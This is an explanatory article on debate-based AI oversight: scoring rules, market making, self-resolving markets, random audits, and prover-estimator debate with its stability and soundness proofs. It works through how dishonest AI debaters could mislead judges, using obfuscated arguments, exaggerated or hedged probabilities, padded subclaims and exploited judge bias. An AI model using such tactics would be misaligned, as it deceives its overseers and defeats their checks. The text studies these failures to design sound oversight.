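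Recursive debate avoids some of this. A commenter compares it with market making on the task of adding up a long list of numbers when the judge can add only two at a time. In debate, the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the list's length, as in the prime-counting example, while in market making the adversary seems to need a step for almost every number. Hubinger replies that the adversary could quote the predictor's own totals for each half of the list, leaving the judge one addition to check. But early in training those totals may be wrong, and wrong answers can support each other. In the commenter's example, a judge accepts that 8 − 5 = 2 because the predictor says 2 + 5 = 8, and accepts that 2 + 5 = 8 because the predictor says 8 − 5 = 2. Whether training would correct such circular errors is an empirical question.

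The proposal also requires a myopic adversary, one that cares only about the effect of its current argument. An adversary that planned ahead could release information slowly and collect a reward each time the prediction moved. Hubinger thinks developers could enforce this kind of myopia more easily than the kind ordinary debate needs, where a model must ignore everything beyond the current debate. That is plausible, since checking whether a model plans ahead at all should be easier than checking how far ahead it plans, but it is still a conjecture.

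Experiments so far haven't tested the incentives. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes (2024) built a working toy version but left out the reinforcement learning. In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) prompted each of 16 models to play both predictor and adversary for up to ten predictions, then compared the accuracy of the last prediction with that of the first. For the Qwen models, the average gain was between 6% and 10% on each of five tests of factual, ethical and commonsense judgment. For the GPT and Llama models, the average change ranged from a loss of 1% to a gain of 5%. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 pairings of a model with a test, so the paper's claim of consistent improvement is too strong. The gains show that a model sometimes benefits from reconsidering its answer. But because no model earned a reward for its predictions,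 they are little evidence of what a reward-maximizing predictor would report.

### Other agents' reports

Peer prediction pays people for reports that nobody can verify by comparing them with other people's reports. A developer could do the same with AI systems. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use a version of the logarithmic score in which another agent's probability r replaces the outcome. An agent that reports p receives

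r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p).

A debater's best report is the average value of r it expects. This can be higher or lower than its belief, depending on whether the other agent sees its report first.

A debater scored against another debater's stated probability should hedge if the other debater hasn't seen its evidence. Suppose a claim starts out at 50%, and two debaters each receive a private clue that is right 80% of the time. A debater whose clue indicates the claim is true believes it with 80% probability, but thinks there is only a 68% chance that the other debater's clue agrees. The other debater will report 80% if its clue agrees and 20% otherwise, which averages 60.8%. The first debater should therefore report about 61%, even though it is 80% confident.

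If the other agent sees the report, the first agent has a reason to exaggerate. In the extreme case, the other agent knows nothing and repeats whatever it hears, so the first agent earns −0.50 for saying 80% and 0, the highest possible score, for saying 100%.

The solution of Srinivasan and colleagues is to score agents against somebody who knows much more than they do. Agents state their probabilities one after another, each seeing all the earlier ones, and after each report there is a fixed chance that the market closes. The last agent's probability r then settles most of the payments. An agent that moved the forecast from p₀ to p receives

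r log(p/p₀) + (1 − r) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

The final few agents get a flat fee, because too little new information arrives after them to score them fairly. For everyone else, honesty is an equilibrium if enough agents follow, because the later agents' clues outweigh the effect of any exaggeration. If each agent's clue is right 80% of the time, the paper's formula guarantees that 21 further clues bring the expected final forecast within one percentage point of an agent's own belief, whatever that agent reports. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, the formula guarantees this only after 149 further clues.

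Honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. Suppose the market opens at 50% and every agent repeats 50%. An agent that moves the forecast to 80% because it knows something would expect to lose 0.22, since the final report will still be 50%, so no agent has a reason to report what it knows. The scoring formula does make this outcome worse for the group than honesty, because agents who never change the forecast all earn zero, while informed, honest agents earn more than zero on average. Rewarding agreement alone would be much worse, because agents could all say 100% to everything and get the top score.

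The proof also assumes that the agents' clues are independent of one another once we know whether the claim is true. This is doubtful for AI debaters, because copies of one model share their training and therefore many of their mistakes, so 149 copies that repeat one error don't provide 149 independent clues. Two debaters are also far fewer than the number of agents the proof needs, and in a zero-sum game each would have a reason to make its own report hard for the other to predict. A more workable design might put a series of trusted models at the end of the market, an option that Srinivasan and colleagues mention, though not specifically for AI.

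*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a language model's answer by how much it helps an expert predict what other models will say. The method assumes the expert is honest, but they can be weak and easy to fool.

Human markets provide little evidence that a market can work without real results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which got 75% of them right. The replications took so long that the organizers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results, so their accuracy doesn't show that a market can do without them. The review also describes a market that resolves to its own price as a bubble with no fundamental value. This criticism applies best to ordinary markets settled that way, which lack the theoretical argument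 for honesty that supports the design of Srinivasan and colleagues. That design still needs an experimental test.

### Random audits

Suppose an expert could settle any claim, but only at great expense. The developer can then send a random fraction α of claims to the expert and multiply the score of each audited claim by 1/α, with a score of zero for the rest. If S is the score a claim would get from an audit, its expected reward is

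α × (S/α) + (1 − α) × 0 = S.

This is the same as if the expert checked everything, so honesty is still the best strategy under a proper rule. The multiplication is unnecessary when every claim has the same chance α of being audited, but it is essential when some claims are more likely to be audited than others.

Random audits make the score noisier. Suppose an honest debater gives 80% to claims that are true 80% of the time. If the expert checks every claim, the Brier loss averages 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.24. If the expert checks 1% of claims and the developer multiplies each loss by 100, the average is still 0.16, but the standard deviation rises to 2.88. The developer then needs 144 times as many claims to measure the average equally well. Because the expert checks only one in a hundred of them, the number of checks rises by 44%. Random audits therefore save expert time per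 claim, but they don't reduce the total expert time needed for a given precision. They suit a developer who can run many debates cheaply.

An audit also works only if an expert can check the claim. No expert can promptly settle a claim about the distant future, or find the flaw in an obfuscated argument at a reasonable cost. If the expert makes mistakes, the debater will predict the expert's verdict rather than the truth, just as it would predict a judge's.

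*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) found that, for a broad range of peer-prediction methods, using other agents' reports whenever there is no audit doesn't reduce the number of audits needed. It compared this combined scheme with a plain one that ignores other agents' reports and relies on audits alone to make honesty the best strategy whatever the others do. The combined scheme only has to meet a weaker requirement, that honesty be an equilibrium everybody prefers to the alternatives, yet it needs at least as many audits. Peer prediction may still be worthwhile when audits are very expensive. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) measures a peer-prediction method by the share of tasks an expert would have to check for spot-checking to work equally well, and notes that several ordinary workers can cost much less than one expert.

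### Choosing which claims to check

Random audits work because the claims the expert checks are typical of all the claims a debater makes. But in many debate protocols, the opponent chooses which claim is checked, as in prover-estimator debate, where one model looks for errors in another's probabilities. A good opponent will choose claims that are likely to be false.

Suppose the opponent disputes 10% of a debater's true claims and 50% of its false ones, and the developer scores only the disputed claims. If the debater believes a claim is 80% likely to be true, the chance that the claim is true and disputed is 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08, and the chance that it is false and disputed is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. Given that the claim is disputed, the chance that it is true is only 0.08/0.18, or 44%. The debater therefore gets its best expected score by reporting 44%, even under the Brier score. If undisputed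 claims carry no penalty, the debater will also favor any number that makes a dispute less likely.

The developer can avoid this by letting the opponent set each claim's probability of being checked instead of choosing which claim to check. For example, every claim might have at least a 1% chance of a check, which the opponent could raise to 50% for claims it finds suspicious. The developer would then select claims at random using these probabilities and divide each checked claim's score by its probability of being checked. On average, each claim then contributes its full score whatever probability the opponent chose, so the debater should again say 80%. The opponent can still direct most of the expert's time to doubtful claims. However, when a claim with a 1% chance is checked, its score is multiplied by 100, so the rewards will be noisy.

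This correction comes from research on decision markets, in which experts forecast the results of several possible actions before someone chooses one. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) give an example in which an expert gains by steering a company to the worse investment. The company will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts are a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and two-fifths for wind. The expert agrees about wind but thinks the chance for solar is only one-third. If she reports this honestly, the company picks wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she also falsely claims that wind can't make a profit, the company picks solar, and her correction to the solar forecast earns her an expected 2/9.

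Chen and colleagues credit Othman and Sandholm with first noticing this problem for a single expert. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty can be the best strategy in such a market only if every action has some chance of being chosen, and that dividing each score by that chance is enough to restore the incentive. The company would therefore occasionally have to make the investment it thinks is worse. It can make this as unlikely as it likes, but the payments then vary more. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests having experts forecast an observable stand-in for the result, so that their scores don't depend on the action taken. The problem is easier to handle in debate if the random choice only decides which claims to audit, because spending an expert's time on an unpromising claim is much less wasteful than building the wrong power plant.

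A debater can also distort its score by choosing which claims to make. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result, when the client always follows the recommendation. If the client pays by the Brier score, the expert does best by recommending whatever is easiest to predict. An action that is certain to end badly earns a perfect score, so the expert would recommend it over a better action whose result is uncertain. They prove that a rule that never rewards a bad recommendation can elicit only how good the recommended action's results will be on average. In effect, such a rule gives or sells the expert shares in the project.

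A debater that divides its own argument into subclaims has similar freedom. Under the Brier score, an honest debater receives an average penalty of 0.25 for a subclaim with a 50% chance of being true and no penalty for an obvious truth, so it can improve its average by padding its argument with obvious truths. Rewarding the difference between the two debaters' scores removes this gain, because both debaters will give an obvious truth the same probability. But this encourages a debater to choose subclaims on which it expects to be better calibrated than its opponent, and these may have little bearing on the question in dispute.

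## How does prover-estimator debate reward calibrated estimates?

In prover-estimator debate, one debater, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives them probabilities. The prover then picks a subclaim to pursue, even though letting an opponent choose which claim to check can spoil a proper scoring rule. The estimator loses if the prover can tell which probabilities are too high or too low, so it has a reason to give probabilities whose errors the prover can't predict.

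Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) introduced the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* to deal with obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can feasibly find. Their July 2026 revision corrects an error in the original main theorem and changes some of the rules.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could tell which half of Alice's count was wrong. Barnes and Christiano found that an honest debater often can't do this. They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to factor it.

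Suppose a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so the debater splits the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains one. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but not which. It picks a range to challenge, and the debater splits that range in the same way. If the honest debater could pick the right range every time, it would find a factor after about 1,000 picks and break the encryption that depends on this number being hard to factor. If it has to guess, the debate almost certainly ends at a number that isn't a factor, and the judge sides with the dishonest debater.

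The honest debater can offer its own argument that RSA-2048 isn't prime, by giving the result of a test and a proof that the test always recognizes numbers that aren't prime. But the liar can answer that some step of the proof must be wrong and that it doesn't know which. The judge now has two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's has a flaw somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

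Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a judge, since the honest debater could probably explain that checking the test's proof is much easier than factoring. They worried more about their physics problems. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied.

They also give a general recipe, which is easiest to see in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, the debater picks a statement A that it considers 50% likely, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because in logic a false statement implies everything. The debater then defends each claim in the same way with a new 50–50 statement. This gives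 four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be that one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and only one is false, so checking one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding it.

The 2018 theorem about PSPACE doesn't help here, because it assumes perfect play, and perfect play against the factoring argument requires factoring the number. In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published a protocol that avoids obfuscation by making the debater write out its entire argument, which gives up the brevity of recursive debate. A programmer held to the same standard would have to document their code in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

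### How the protocol works

Prover-estimator debate doesn't ask the honest side to find the flaw. The estimator only has to say how likely each subclaim is. The debate has d levels of subclaims and a setting ρ, which limits how delicate an argument can be. It proceeds as follows:

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true or false.
2. The estimator gives a probability p̂ that the claim is true. The protocol draws "true" or "false" at random with this probability, and the prover earns a small initial reward if the draw matches its answer.
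3. The prover says whether p̂ is too low, about right or too high.
4. The prover breaks the claim into q subclaims. A rule fixed in advance determines the claim's truth from theirs. For example, it might require all of them to be true, or most of them.
5. The estimator gives a joint distribution, which is a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
6. The protocol draws one combination from this distribution, applies the rule, and pays the prover or the estimator.
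7. The prover picks one subclaim to pursue. The estimator's probability for that subclaim becomes the new p̂, and play returns to step 3.
8. When no levels remain, the prover again says whether p̂ is too low, about right or too high, and a person then judges the claim directly.

The prover's payoff in each round is

r^k · A · (M_D − p̂)

and the estimator's payoff is the same amount with the sign reversed. The symbols mean:

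- k is the number of levels still to go. It starts at d and reaches 0 at the human check.
- r is 1/ρ. With ρ = 4, the multiplier r^k grows from 1/16 to 1/4 to 1 over a debate with two levels.
- A is the prover's claim about the direction of the error: +1 for "too low", 0 for "about right" and −1 for "too high".
- M_D is 1 if the combination drawn in step 6 makes the current claim true, and 0 if it makes the claim false. At the human check, the person's verdict takes its place.
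- p̂ is the probability that the estimator gave the current claim one round earlier.

Before the human check, the payoff depends on whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent from one round to the next. If the estimator gave a claim 40% and its new joint distribution implies 70%, a prover that said "too low" gains 0.3 times the multiplier on average, and one that said "too high" loses the same amount. The prover must choose the direction before seeing the new distribution. The initial reward in step 2 is r^(d+1), which is 1/64 when ρ = 4 and d = 2.

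At the end, the person judges evidence supplied by a copy of the prover that hasn't seen the debate, so the prover can't tailor that evidence to the path the debate took.

Suppose a dishonest prover tries to obfuscate by splitting the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges, each equally likely to contain the smaller factor, and claiming that none of them does. Exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0. It gives each subclaim a 0.9 probability of being true, because its joint distribution puts equal probability on each subclaim being the only false one.

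These numbers are consistent. Every combination in the distribution contains a false subclaim, so M_D is always 0, which matches the estimator's probability for the main claim. Next, the prover picks a range. For simplicity, suppose a person can now check it. If the prover says that 0.9 is too low, its expected gain is

0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.09 − 0.09 = 0.

Saying "too high" reverses the signs and also gives zero. The prover can't gain from its lie unless it finds the flaw, and the estimator didn't have to find the flaw. The prover also gets no initial reward, because the estimator gave the prover's answer zero probability of being right.

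If the prover splits the chosen range into ten again, the estimator can repeat the method. It now gives each smaller range a 0.99 probability of containing no factor, and the prover's expected gain is still zero.

The estimator needs to give a joint distribution here. If it could give only a separate probability of 90% for each of the ten subclaims, and the protocol treated the subclaims as independent, the implied chance that all ten were true would be 35%. The prover could then exploit the gap between 35% and 0. To bring the implied chance down to 1%, the estimator would have to lower each probability to about 63%, and the prover could exploit that error at the human check.

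Conditional probabilities wouldn't work here either. As in the earlier 100-step argument, the last subclaim would correctly get 0%, although a person who checked it alone would usually find it true. A prover could pick the tenth range, claim the estimate was "too low", and gain 0.9 on average even though the estimator had made no mistake.

The July 2026 correction, which concerns the same distinction, defines the protocol's stability requirement by marginal probabilities (the overall probability of each subclaim) instead of conditional ones. The forum post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, June 2025) describes the older protocol, in which the estimator may make its probabilities conditional and the judge decides whether they are consistent. The prover wins or loses a set amount each round, regardless of the size of the error.

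### Stability

Because the estimator is allowed to be unsure, it could deny an honest prover's true claim and hide the lie by making each subclaim's probability slightly too low. The protocol therefore works only for arguments in which small errors in the subclaims' probabilities can't add up to a large error in the claim's probability.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, at every step, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. This must hold for every ε and however the errors are related to one another. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

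The paper's example is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. Suppose 40 of 60 studies support the drug. To overturn the majority, at least 10 of the 40 must be wrong, leaving no more than 30 in favor. Picking those 10 at random spreads the error as evenly as possible. Each supporting study is then wrong with probability 1/4, and the conclusion is certain to be wrong. The conclusion's error probability is four times that of each supporting study, so this argument has ρ = 4.

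By the same reasoning, if s of the 60 studies support the drug, s − 30 of them must fail, so ρ is s/(s − 30).

| Studies in favor, out of 60 | Failures needed to overturn the claim | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 2 |
| 50 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 10 | 4 |
| 35 | 5 | 7 |
| 31 | 1 | 31 |

A narrow majority is much more delicate than a clear one, and an argument that needs all of its subclaims is even more delicate. If an argument has 60 necessary steps, an error in one step chosen at random always defeats the conclusion, although each step is wrong with probability only 1/60, so ρ = 60. The factoring argument with ten ranges has ρ = 10 for the same reason.

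A prover can sometimes make an argument more stable by adding evidence. In code review, it might supply many tests of the same behavior, so that the case for the code still holds if any one test is in doubt. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a prover can make an unstable argument stable by voting over enough independent pieces of evidence for each basic claim.

The evidence has to be independent. If three independent tests are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 90% of the time. The protocol doesn't check for independence, so a developer who uses voting has to establish it some other way. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person shown three pieces of evidence could tell that they were independent. Wrongly assuming independence is a safety concern because it could make a bad argument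 look strong.

### Why honesty pays for the prover

Completeness is the guarantee that an honest prover can win. It requires a stable argument whose subclaims the prover can answer correctly. Honesty then earns the prover an expected payoff of at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

whatever the estimator does, and however much computing power it has. If the stability condition and the condition on the prover's knowledge each hold for a share 1 − γ of questions, the guarantee covers at least a share 1 − 2γ.

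An example with ρ = 4 and d = 2 shows why. Suppose the main claim is true because 40 of 60 subclaims support it, and a similar majority of further subclaims supports each of those. The prover says the claim is true. An honest estimator agrees, the prover receives its initial reward of 1/64, and later rounds give no reward.

A dishonest estimator could instead give the main claim a probability of 0, which deprives the prover of the initial reward. But the estimator must then choose probabilities for the subclaims, while the prover says "too low" in every round and pursues the subclaim with the largest error. The table shows the prover's expected payoffs.

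| Estimator's strategy | Initial reward | First level | Second level | Human check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 1/64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/64 |
| Lies about the main claim, then tells the truth | 0 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Also gives the supporting subclaims 75% | 0 | 0 | 1/16 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Also gives the supporting claims below them 94% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

If the estimator gives correct probabilities for the subclaims immediately, it loses the full gap between 0 and 1, multiplied by 1/16, to the prover. It can postpone this loss by spreading its error over the 40 supporting subclaims and giving each of them 75%. Stability prevents it from using smaller errors. In the next round, the gap is only 1/4, but the multiplier has grown to 1/4, so the loss is again 1/16. If the estimator spreads the error once more, the gap falls to 1/16 and the multiplier rises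 to 1. Each level of subclaims can shrink the error by at most a factor of ρ, and the multiplier grows by exactly that factor, so postponing the loss never reduces it.

The general sum shows that mixtures of these strategies don't help either. Let ε₃ be the estimator's error on the main claim, ε₂ its largest error on the subclaims, and ε₁ its largest error one level further down. Compared with being honest, the estimator gains at most

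ε₃/64 + (4ε₂ − ε₃)/16 + (4ε₁ − ε₂)/4 − ε₁.

The terms in ε₂ and ε₁ cancel, leaving −3ε₃/64. An estimator that lies completely about the main claim, so that ε₃ = 1, therefore ends up at least 3/64 worse off. (The published proof writes the last term as +ε₀, apparently a misprint, since the sum works only if it is −ε₁.)

### Indistinguishable from the truth

Ordinary calibration isn't enough to stop a dishonest prover from gaining by its dishonesty, which the protocol also has to do, even when the honest side can't answer the subclaims.

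Suppose a prover's arguments contain equal numbers of subclaims about arithmetic and chemistry. All the arithmetic subclaims are true, and 80% of the chemistry ones are. An estimator that assigns every subclaim a probability of 90% is perfectly calibrated, because 90% of them are true overall. But the prover can mark the estimate as too low for arithmetic subclaims and too high for chemistry ones, gaining 0.1 on average at the human check either way. To prevent this, the estimator must assign 100% to arithmetic subclaims and 80% to chemistry ones.

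The estimator therefore needs probabilities that are right within every group of subclaims that the prover can recognize. Dwork, Kim and colleagues developed the idea behind this requirement in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020). They imagine a medical board auditing a program that estimates each patient's probability of surviving for five years. The board receives patient files with either the real outcomes or outcomes drawn at random from the program's probabilities. The program passes if the board can't tell which it has received.

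How hard this is depends on what the board can see and do. It might see only the files and outcomes, or also the program's predictions. It might also be able to ask the program about other patients or read its code. Dwork and colleagues prove that when the board sees the predictions, passing the test is essentially equivalent to multi-calibration, which here means being calibrated within each group that the board's methods can pick out.

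An indistinguishable prediction can still be far from the truth in each individual case. Suppose half of the patients are certain to survive and the other half certain to die, but no feasible analysis of their files can separate the groups. A program that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival then passes the test. The estimator does the same when it gives each of the ten ranges 0.9.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use almost the same definition. Let x be the question and its subclaims, and let h(x) be the estimator's distribution over their answers. A test f is any calculation that the prover could make from x, a set of answers and h(x), with a result between −1 and 1. The estimator is indistinguishable from the truth to within δ if, for every such test,

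|E f(x, z, h(x)) − E f(x, z′, h(x))| < δ.

Here z stands for the correct answers, z′ for answers drawn from the estimator's own distribution, and E for the average over questions and random draws. The prover's payoffs are tests of this kind, so the prover can gain almost nothing by looking for errors if the estimator meets the condition.

Ordinary calibration fits the same definition, but with much weaker tests that use only the stated probability and the outcome. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) uses this view to unify recent work on calibration. Different measures of calibration error correspond to different sets of tests for distinguishing outcomes drawn from the predicted probabilities from real outcomes. In prover-estimator debate, the tests depend on the prover's abilities, so the estimator needs better estimates to pass when the prover is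 more capable.

### Why lying doesn't pay

Soundness is the guarantee against a dishonest prover. For every strategy the prover might use, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff V to

E[V] ≤ P(prover's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

The term η is a small allowance for the estimator's remaining errors. When ρ = 4 and d = 2, a prover that always answers correctly can earn about 1/64 per debate, one that is right 80% of the time can earn about 1/80, and one that is always wrong can earn only η. Soundness doesn't require the argument to be stable or its subclaims to be answerable.

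The bound holds because the estimator's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth. In every round after the initial reward, the prover can gain only a tiny amount on average, because it can't predict the direction of the estimator's errors. Its only other gain is the initial reward, which it gets when the estimator's first probability agrees with the prover's answer. Since this probability is also indistinguishable from the truth, the prover gets the initial reward about as often as its answer is right.

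Brown-Cohen and colleagues build the estimator gradually in their proof. They start by giving every combination of answers equal probability. If some test can distinguish these probabilities from the truth, they adjust them in the direction given by the test, then look for another test. They show that after a limited number of adjustments in this procedure, a form of online gradient descent, no test succeeds.

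The resulting estimator is a circuit, meaning a calculation made of many small steps called gates, and each gate can consult the prover. Its size is at most of order

q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²

where q is the number of subclaims per level and n is the length of the question in bits. The size grows exponentially with q, because the estimator has to handle all 2^q combinations of answers. For ten subclaims, 2^(3q) is already about a billion. For the 60 drug studies, it would be a 55-digit number. The prover would have to break such arguments into much smaller groups.

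The two guarantees together say what training should produce. Suppose the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then chooses its best response. Game theorists call a stable outcome of this arrangement a Stackelberg equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that at any such equilibrium

P(prover's answer is right) > 1 − 5ε

provided that three kinds of failure are small. Stable arguments with answerable subclaims must exist for almost all questions. The estimator's allowance η must be at most ε/ρ^(d+1). Each debater must also come within that same distance of its best possible payoff. The questions without a suitable argument contribute 2ε to the total, the estimator's errors contribute ε, and the debaters' imperfect play contributes the other 2ε.

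For 95% accuracy, ε must be 0.01. A small debate with two levels and three subclaims per level, two of which support each claim, has ρ = 2, so η must be 0.01/8, or 0.00125. Leaving out the constant factor, the bound on the estimator's size is then about 4 billion times n. The argument has only nine basic claims, so a person could check them all. The bound is useful as a proof that the compute required doesn't increase sharply with the difficulty of the subclaims, but it isn't a realistic estimate of the compute needed for training, which might be far less.

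The proof also gives no practical way to find this estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that nobody could run the procedure, because each adjustment requires the correct answers, which the debate is supposed to supply. They suggest updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover, so that the prover always trains against something close to a best response. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe an early attempt to train small language models this way, which failed to elicit truthful reasoning.

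If training works, the prover's average payoff is some evidence of it. With ρ = 4, d = 2 and η = 0.0001, an average payoff of 0.015 implies that the prover is right at least 95% of the time. But this holds only if the estimator is playing close to its best response, since a prover can also earn a high payoff by beating a poor estimator. The guarantee is also an average over questions, so the prover can still be wrong about any particular one.

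### When the prover knows more

The payoff at the human check rewards honest probabilities only if the prover knows no more than the estimator. Suppose the estimator believes a single claim with probability q and reports probability p. (Here q is a belief, as in the discussion of scoring rules, and no longer the number of subclaims.)

If the prover has the same information as the estimator, it also assigns the claim probability q. It says "too low" when p is below q and "too high" when p is above q, and expects to gain |q − p|. The estimator avoids expected loss by reporting p = q.

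Now suppose the prover knows whether the claim is true. It says "too low" for a true claim and gains 1 − p, or "too high" for a false one and gains p. The estimator's expected loss is therefore

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p.

This is the absolute-difference score, which isn't proper. For an estimator that is 70% sure, the expected losses are:

| Estimator's report | Prover has the same information | Prover knows the truth |
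|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

An estimator that considers a claim 70% likely does best against a prover that knows the truth by reporting 100%. The payoff then rewards overconfidence that a proper scoring rule would penalize.

If the prover can also choose among several subclaims, the distortion may go the other way. Suppose the prover knows which of the ten ranges contains the factor. If the estimator gives each subclaim a probability of 0.9, the prover picks the false one, says "too high" and gains 0.9. The estimator can cut this gain to 0.5 by giving every subclaim a probability of 0.5. For example, it can use a joint distribution in which five of the ten subclaims, chosen at random, are false. Those probabilities still imply that the main claim is false, so the earlier consistency check does not penalize the estimator. The estimator now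 does best by reporting less confidence in each subclaim than it has.

Neither distortion contradicts the theorem, because the estimator in the soundness proof can consult the prover at every gate. A commenter on the forum post asked what happens when the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. He thinks the prover shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar model that can see its reasoning or its context. He agrees that the guarantee fails if the prover is a stronger or very different model.

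This means the estimator can be calibrated only if it has access to the prover's information. A developer who wants to use the estimator's probabilities should therefore test it against provers with private knowledge as well as copies of itself.

The human check can also distort the estimates if the judge has a consistent bias. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, imagines a judge who finds positively worded claims likely and negatively worded ones unlikely, regardless of their content. The prover can choose wordings for which the judge's answers contradict each other. The estimator then loses either by disagreeing with the judge or by being inconsistent. Irving agrees that systematic human error is a big issue and says it could undermine debate even if training worked perfectly.

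### Long arguments remain out of reach

Commenting on the forum post, Barnes praised the technical work but said that it shouldn't greatly change anyone's mind about obfuscated arguments. She read the stability condition as excluding every argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs all of its steps. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve the examples from the original 2020 post.

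Even if the prover in the ten-subclaim example is honest and all ten subclaims are true, the estimator can still claim that one is false, that it doesn't know which, and that each is 90% likely to be true. The prover can say "too low" about any of them, but gains only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 at the human check. If the argument has 1,000 necessary steps, the estimator can put each at 99.9%, and the prover gains only 0.001. A dishonest prover with a single hidden flaw gains nothing on average, so the difference between the honest and dishonest provers' payoffs shrinks as the argument gets longer.

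Barnes was commenting on the older definition. The July 2026 definition doesn't exclude long chains of necessary steps outright, but their overhead is very large. Consider a proof with 1,024 steps, divided into halves ten times. Each division has ρ = 2 because both halves must be correct, so an honest prover is guaranteed only 1/2^11, or 1/2,048, per debate. To reward honesty reliably, η must be smaller than that, which puts a factor of more than 4 million into the bound on the estimator's size. By comparison, checking the entire proof takes 1,024 judgments. Li and colleagues, whose October 2026 protocol covers the same class of arguments, prove that a protocol can't avoid overhead of order ρ^d if it can use human judgments only by asking for them.

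Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. He said an honest argument must be stable and compact, and the prover must know how to answer its subclaims. He also thought most debate experiments since 2020 had been too small to detect obfuscation, and he wanted new datasets and more experiments with people.

Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, asked why Barnes wasn't more impressed. He pointed out that obfuscated arguments should now be a problem only for completeness, meaning that an honest prover may fail to establish a true claim but a dishonest one can no longer benefit from a false claim. Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem, since a judge can get soundness by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, and the hard part is accepting the honest arguments that look the same.

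Barnes seems right that the protocol leaves this part unsolved. But a judge can only ignore suspicious arguments if it recognizes them, whereas the protocol removes the reward for obfuscation without anyone having to identify it. The protocol also handles large but stable arguments, such as the drug studies, better than a blanket refusal does.

How much this matters depends on how often honest arguments can be made stable. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in her experiments could plausibly have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims as computer-checked Lean proofs and use prover-estimator debate for uncertain empirical ones.

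Pfau doubts that independent evidence will always be available. He proposes a dataset of questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the textbook's proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics wouldn't settle the question. The debaters would have to argue about which proof is more natural, and Pfau says it is unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

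## Can challenges and stakes replace a score on confidence?

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator assigns a probability to each subclaim, and the prover earns points by predicting errors in those probabilities. Other designs rely less on probabilities and more on challenges. An opponent who thinks a debater has overstated its case can challenge it, sometimes taking a penalty to do so, and a debater that fails the challenge loses points or the whole debate. Only some of these designs still use probabilities.

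### Stopping the debate over one number

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) starts with a simple game in which one debater, Alice, writes out every step of her argument. Her opponent, Bob, points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. One motivating example is a long contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A model drafts too many contracts during training for people to read them all, so a person reads only the sentence Bob picks out.

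The name refers to two limits on work. The debaters do little more work than it would take to solve the problem, and the judge does far less. This protocol, mentioned earlier, avoids obfuscation because Bob can go through the written steps until he finds the flaw.

The simple game assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. Since they often disagree, the main version of the protocol uses probabilities. The debaters follow a fixed set of instructions one step at a time:

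1. Alice states the probability that the answer at this step is yes. If the step calls for human judgment, this is the probability that a person would say yes.
2. Each debater supplies a random number, and the protocol combines the two to draw a yes or a no with Alice's probability. One honest debater is enough to keep the draw fair.
3. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it.
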